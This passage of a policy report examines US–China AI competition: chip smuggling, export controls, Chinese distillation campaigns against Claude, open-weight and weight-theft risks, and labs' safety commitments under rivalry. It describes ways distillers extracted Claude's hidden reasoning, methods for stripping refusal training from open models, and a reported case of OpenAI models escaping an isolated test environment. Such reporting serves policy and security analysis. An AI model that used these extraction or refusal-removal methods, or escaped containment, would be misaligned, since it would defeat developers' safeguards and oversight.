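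Nobody has a reliable total, and even a single company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company, the auditors found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

According to the most widely quoted total, from Nanos and colleagues, the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. But a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, including its other equipment, so 0.8 to 1.2 million is likelier.

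Much of the evidence behind that figure is private, but Nanos and colleagues publish the part based on trade records. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of the difference is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. Some of these could contain legal chips, but the 40,000 licensed H200s, at eight to a server, would account for about $2 billion at most, and Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The records are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they do not establish the 1.5 gigawatt figure.

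Rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. The Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres and that ByteDance was deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. That is roughly a hundred times the new threshold, and enough for a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. American clouds are a further source. Even a modest share of their capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%, according to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

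| What reached Chinese users | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Servers smuggled through Malaysia, 2024–25 | Over $3 billion, or about 95,000 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's | Juniewicz |
| All smuggled chips, 2024–25 | Over 450,000 | Tavenner, citing another estimate |
| All restricted Nvidia chips in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly a million chips | Nanos and colleagues |
| Smuggled and rented chips together | Almost half of China's AI compute | Grunewald |

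The Malaysian figure comes from Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which compares $3.8 billion of server imports in China's records with $0.6 billion of exports in Malaysia's. It is so much lower partly because it covers only one route.

Chipmaking machines have also reached China, often legally. The United States restricted sales of many machines only to named factories, so others could keep buying them. The Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion with major foreign toolmakers in 2024, and that its share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. SemiAnalysis described two factory buildings, one on the American blacklist and the other free to import, joined by a bridge that carries silicon wafers. Once a machine is in China, American officials need Beijing's permission to visit it, and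 Chinese security staff escort them.

### Signs of scarcity

Chinese companies would not pay smugglers' prices if they could easily get American chips. In November 2026, a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market after a sharp rise (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). By then, Nvidia had also required its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. AI chips are scarce everywhere, and prices can rise because of growing demand as well as tighter supply. The premium Chinese buyers pay over buyers elsewhere is therefore a better measure of how hard it is for them to get chips than the price itself.

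Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less compute for training. The report is more convincing than the interview because it admitted a weakness in DeepSeek's own product.

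Reuters reported in November 2026 on delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If each release brings the company equally close to the frontier, releasing every twelve months instead of every six would make its newest model three months older on average, and up to six months older just before the next release. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and people at the company have a reason to emphasise the harm while the bureau decides whom to license.

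In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has ample electricity, so chips are the constraint. A Chinese developer could make up some of the difference by combining smaller sites or by renting computing capacity abroad, which is why the rental rule could matter so much.

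### Huawei and the case that controls backfire

Critics, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, say the controls have created a competitor. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported. DeepSeek had previously relied mainly on Nvidia.

However, serving a model is easier than training one. According to the Select Committee, Chinese companies train their best models on American chips and use domestic chips largely for less demanding work. DeepSeek's announcement fits that pattern. Serving users with Ascend chips still helps DeepSeek train better models, because it frees Nvidia chips for research.

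Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. American officials thought it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put production at 805,000 that year and 507,000 the year before. The two estimates may cover different things. Even the higher figures are weak evidence of what China can manufacture, because Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. The Select Committee says that Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered such dies as if for its own products and passed them to Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so even if every chip SemiAnalysis counted in both years was a 910C, Huawei would have needed only 2.6 million dies. All of its output in those two years could therefore have used TSMC dies obtained through a failure to enforce the controls.

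SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that this stockpile would run out within nine months and that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it by then. The Select Committee wrote in April 2026 that SMIC had yet to make advanced processors in volume and that China had almost no high-bandwidth memory of its own. Live traffic on Ascend 950s suggests that Huawei has at least some supply, but DeepSeek did not say how many chips it was using.

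China is also making more of its own chipmaking equipment. Domestic suppliers' share of the equipment used in Chinese factories rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to reports cited by the Select Committee, partly because officials pressed chipmakers to buy locally. The American controls gave them a reason to do so, but Beijing had wanted its own chip industry since years before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of the rise.

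The efficiency of Chinese models is weaker evidence than it seems that chip controls have backfired. Companies use less of what is expensive, as Moonshot did in designing Kimi K3. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of their methods, so American developers can use those methods too, on far more chips. Efficiency makes the chip shortage less harmful to Chinese developers, but it does not give them an advantage over American ones.

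### Estimating the effect without a comparison

No one can observe how far behind China would be without chip controls. Chinese developers also had smaller budgets than American ones, and Beijing itself banned some purchases of Nvidia chips, while distillation and published research shortened the lag. A lag of four to eight months is therefore compatible with the controls having had a large effect or very little.

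The effect of the controls on China's lag can be estimated roughly from prices. AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, the same budgets would have bought 1.6 times as much compute without the controls. By the falling-cost formula, that would have shortened the lag by about four months if the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, or by about two and a half months if it falls tenfold. The true effect could be larger if Chinese companies would have spent more on chips they could buy openly, or smaller if catching up takes less compute than leading.

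If smuggled and rented chips make up half of China's compute, as Grunewald roughly estimates, cutting all of them off would double the American advantage in compute. By the same formula, that would add six months to the lead at the slower rate of falling costs and three and a half months at the faster one. On these estimates, the months the controls have already gained and those that full enforcement would add are enough for extra testing, but far short of the decades that some researchers think safe superintelligence would need.

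Chipmaking machines offer the closest available comparison between full and partial controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and according to the Select Committee, China still cannot make the most advanced processors at scale. Deep ultraviolet machines remained on sale to most Chinese factories, which bought them in bulk and used them to make chips two generations older. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of machine also differ in how hard they are to replace, but it still supports controls that cover a whole country and begin before it has bought what it needs.

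Any effect of chip controls takes years to appear, because chips already delivered keep working. Nvidia legally sold the H800 in China until late 2023 and the H20 until 2025, so Chinese companies trained their 2026 models partly on chips that had arrived before the latest rules. Suppose the leader starts with five times as much compute as its rival and doubles its stock every year, while the rival's stays the same. After two years the gap is 20 to 1, and the lead the formula implies has grown from 14 months to 26. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to work, because a factory can use its equipment for many years.

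### What the next two years could settle

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. In its strict scenario, Washington blocks smuggling and remote access and reverses the H200 sales, and the ratio in 2027 is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. The last two columns use the falling-cost formula to convert its 2030 figures into a lead.

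| American policy | China's own chip production | Gap in 2030 | Lead if costs fall fourfold a year | Lead if tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows strongly | 3 to 1 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Looser | Grows weakly | 5 to 1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| Strict | Grows strongly | 5 to 1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| Strict | Grows weakly | 17 to 1 | 25 months | 15 months |

The formula gives a longer lead today than government tests show, so the differences between rows are more useful than the totals. Strict enforcement adds about three to four months to the lead if China's chip factories succeed and six to eleven if they fail. So by 2030, controls on chipmaking machines and memory may matter more than controls on finished chips.

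Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first important figure, if analysts can take the chips apart and find out who made the dies and memory. Anthropic cites a forecast that this output will be 2% of Nvidia's. If Huawei produces several times that much using Chinese-made parts, that would support the critics who expect the controls to lose their effect.

Trade records and prices will show whether the leaks have closed. If smuggling falls, China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade should begin to agree, and Chinese buyers should pay a bigger premium over the world price for American chips. If the premium disappears while Chinese companies still want the chips, they have found another way to get them. The number of licences the bureau grants after 17 February 2027 will also matter, because generous licensing would leave the rental route open even under a stricter rule.

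The same deadline allows a rough test of the rental rule. Companies that depended heavily on rented chips should slow down more than those that trained mainly on hardware in China, with the difference starting to show in models released from late 2027. If both groups slow down equally, the rental rule is probably not the cause. If the compute gap doubles, as Rhodium Group projects in its strict scenario, the lag on tests with private questions should grow by three and a half to six months. If the lag is still four to eight months at the end of 2028, a chip shortage probably wasn't what kept Chinese developers behind.

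## How capability spreads without chips

A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips can still open an account with an American AI company and train its own model on the answers from that company's model. Supporters of chip controls often cite this copying, known as distillation, to explain why Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's supply of chips would suggest. Capability also spreads through published weights, stolen files, research papers and people who change jobs, none of which are covered by export licences for hardware.

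### Copying through an account

To distil a particular skill, such as repairing software, a developer sends the stronger model thousands of requests that require that skill. The reasoning that the stronger model writes before its answer is the most useful part of each reply, because the weaker model can learn each step from it. American companies therefore hide this reasoning or supply only a summary.

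Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and hid requests meant to copy Claude among ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day.

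The copying then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of it and gives totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
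| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning that Anthropic sends with each reply so that Claude can use the reasoning later in the same conversation. They saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. They also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

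These are one company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check them. American security agencies made similar accusations in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless but also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. That defence addresses whether copying is wrong and does not establish how much copying took place.

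### What has been tried against it

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, signed by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable, but imposed no penalties. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and let the president freeze their assets. American developers were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to tell one another about distillation campaigns. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou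 Zhou, 2026).

The companies did more, though unevenly. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June. But the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export law allows this.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A filter blocks attempts to extract it and wrongly stops fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, so repeated attempts cost money.

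许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test of how much access to a model's hidden reasoning helps in copying it. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the code-repair test SWE-Bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, but a model trained on summaries can still perform well.

Even a 90% cut might leave a lot of exchanges. Alibaba's 151 million would fall to about 15 million, still more than MiniMax's 13 million as of February. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

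Distillers can also switch to another company's models. By late November Moonshot had reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). In December The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a rush to copy Google's latest models. Distillers pay for what they use, and Anthropic says that refusing them cost it meaningful revenue. A company with weaker defences keeps its revenue from distillers, and as long as one strong model is easy to copy, other companies' defences achieve much less.

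### How much of China's progress it explains

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies found distillation useful, but it does not show how much worse their models would have been without it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them, so only later versions of V3 could have used them.

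The timing also limits how much of Kimi K3 copying can explain. The advisory says Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June 2026 and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to improve a model in post-training but far too little to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

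The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic blocks such requests when they are advanced, so data copied from Claude would contain little about advanced hacking. But Chinese models also fall further behind on hard tests of other skills, which could produce the same pattern.

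Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at hacking, is stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then copied another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because its staff judged both to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos itself. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public kept its skills scarce only briefly, probably in part because another company's safeguards were weaker.

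ByteDance's record suggests that a Chinese developer can nearly catch up without distilling rivals' models. Its founder reportedly banned researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), and Anthropic has not accused the company of distillation. In March 2026, a ByteDance model was only 2.7% behind Claude Opus 4.6 in the ranking that Stanford's AI Index uses. ByteDance is richer than most Chinese developers, so it may have had less need to copy.

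Distillation probably shortens China's lag most in coding and other skills that American companies sell openly, but nobody has measured by how much. It can't remove the lag, because copying can't start until the original model is released. Kratsios concedes in his memorandum that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported.

The recent blocking is a rough test of how much copying mattered. If it mattered a lot, Moonshot and Z.ai should lose ground to ByteDance during 2027, unless Google's models prove just as useful to them. Z.ai's next flagship was already behind schedule in November, but the US restricted rented chips that same month, so the effects of the blocking and the chip restrictions will be hard to separate.

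### Open release

After testing Kimi K3, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

This retraining is easy because developers usually teach a model to refuse only after it has acquired its knowledge and skills. Refusal training changes the model only slightly, so a little more training can undo it. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200. Arditi and colleagues found an even simpler method in 2024. They compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found that refusal in each depended on a single pattern. After they edited the weights to erase that pattern,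 the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, although they could use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering suits specialised knowledge that few customers need, but is much less suited to hacking, which requires largely the same skills as good programming.

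The American response to Chinese open models has mostly concerned who may use them. One bill would stop federal agencies from using them, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the military from using them or models derived from them. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, both were still proposals in October. These measures might protect government computers, but they would not reduce the number of copies in circulation.

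### Stolen weights

A thief could obtain a complete model, even one its owner had never released. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades a developer's defences by which attackers they could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
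| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

RAND judged that companies would need help from national-security agencies to reach level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections at roughly level 3, meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The order suggests he did not think the companies could do it alone.

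One of Anthropic's protections limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in 20 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but would need 17 days at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

Such barriers can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's working systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the company's inadequate isolation. No one stole any weights, but a developer that is wrong about what can get out of its test systems may also be wrong about its other defences.

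Someone who stole a model would still need chips to run it, and the copy would fall behind as the owner trained newer models. But the theft could immediately erase a lead of several months.

### Methods and people

Leading developers keep their best methods secret, but chip controls do little to stop others from finding them independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the most valuable secret may be which ideas work at full scale.

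In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published a training method that gave similar results. By selling o1-preview, OpenAI had shown that lengthy reasoning worked, and rivals could then concentrate on it.

Delaying the spread of methods still has some value. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a follower that learns each method six months late needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. If they cut it tenfold a year, the follower needs about 3.2 times as much.

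Governments can punish people who take files with them. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. It is much harder to stop researchers from using what they remember. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research. He lists 28 measures that could help enforce a treaty's limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and resident auditors. He guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

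A developer that cannot hire an experienced American engineer can now also get some of this know-how through an account with an AI service. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

### The dispute over cryptography

Early in December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but they say these pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their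 models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A weakness in a cipher is a mathematical fact, so someone else can find it without stealing anything. If Chinese models trail American ones as closely in mathematics as they have in other subjects, keeping a finding secret might delay its rediscovery by less than a year.

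Replacing widely used encryption takes far longer. The US government has given itself until 2035 to replace methods that quantum computers could break. The delay is a good reason to keep the details of an attack private while engineers work on a replacement. It doesn't justify ending the search for weaknesses, because researchers abroad would carry on and defenders would learn of the problems later.

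### The order of 12 June 2026

According to lawyers, the US order that shut off Mythos and Fable in June 2026 was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to named buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered any foreign person's access to Mythos and Fable, anywhere in the world.

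An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic considered the problems minor and said other companies' models had them too.

The order led to a worldwide shutdown because it applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. Anthropic could refuse customers in a particular country, but it had no quick way to tell whether a user in Ohio was American or Canadian. Even its own foreign employees in the United States needed a licence. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order still allowed to use them. Companies that reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, and some had to stop work mid-task.

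The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had long said in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. One customer, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

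On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards, which may have made it harder to misuse. But during the shutdown, Alibaba and Z.ai were running campaigns to copy Claude's Opus models, which the order did not cover.

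### How cutting off allies can spread AI

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June order that a country that depends on a service another government can switch off has a reason to find a substitute, even if the two are allies. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

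The easiest substitute is an open-weight model, and the most capable ones are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them, because Washington might try to restrict Chinese open models as well. When reports in July suggested that it was considering such restrictions, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington the same week.

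An access control can therefore encourage the spread it is meant to prevent, because it pushes customers toward companies that publish their weights. The machines that allied governments buy to run these open models can also retrain them.

So far, the evidence of switching consists more of warnings than of purchases. Chinese models already made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, but most of that year came before the order. Switching could be quick, though. A government with suitable machines can start using a Chinese open-weight model within days, whereas Europe began planning Galileo, its satellite navigation system, in the 1990s and offered the first services in 2016. The government would still depend on China for newer versions, which Beijing could withhold.

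Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of continued access to American models. A firm guarantee would remove much of the reason to switch, but Washington would have to give up the power to cut allies off as suddenly as it did in June. GPS suggests that allies might build or download an alternative anyway, since they could never be sure the guarantee would hold.

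## Whether rivalry makes developers cut safety

A rival that catches up, by whatever means, reduces the time for safety work only if the leader responds by being less careful. Premise 2 is that a leader has to do this unless it is well ahead or its rivals must wait too. The leading companies have written much the same idea into their own safety rules. In 2026, though, some of them held models back for weeks or months while American competitors were close behind.

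### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how it handles the most serious risks from its models. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, checked that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

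The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, another may add little danger. But a system that escapes from OpenAI would do damage of its own, no matter how careless other companies have been.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

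In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

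In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It therefore gave up its promise because of competition it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose.

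Anthropic still makes some promises about "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
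| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor close to such a model has weak precautions | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The bottom row is the case that worries people who accept premise 2, and there Anthropic has kept its options open.

### What their leaders and staff say

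By the summer of 2026, many people inside AI companies were saying they wanted to slow down but could not do it alone. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development, and blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the lack of restraint, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had endorsed a slower pace. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) also reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, by then a former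 Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the announcement was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

Sacks had a point, because a company can say "we would slow down if others did" whether or not it means it. Altman did tell reporters that OpenAI need not wait for legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But in November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

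Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years there, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he cited competitive pressure as well as safety, and that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs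 to.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry, since a company with no competitors could also have a poor safety culture or lack a plan.

### What competition has not prevented

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a model of that class until 9 June, fifteen weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another big jump in hacking ability, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted.

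In July, after its models had broken out of a test environment, OpenAI paused model training, according to Altman. Anthropic has also finished some safety work early. It aimed by January 2027 to at least match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways past its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October.

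Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six people from the non-profit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

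In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working inside an AI company can restrain it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that heavy fines enforce the law. He also expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He is right that evaluators without legal powers cannot stop a release, but they can make it harder for a company to hide that it has cut a test short.

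The clearest case of restraint was Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying its newest model by six weeks. The company had found that its classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse, were not good enough for a model that strong. It also limited its own staff's use of the model and said it would try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to train later ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

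Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the four to eight months by which Chinese models trailed in government tests. Six weeks is probably longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google, whose best models were 3 points behind on Artificial Analysis' index in early December. Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because a company with almost no lead can wait at least a few weeks.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The June shutdown of Mythos and Fable followed a report that researchers could get past their safeguards, and releasing a stronger model with weak classifiers would have risked another shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious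 from outside.

### American rivals, investors and China

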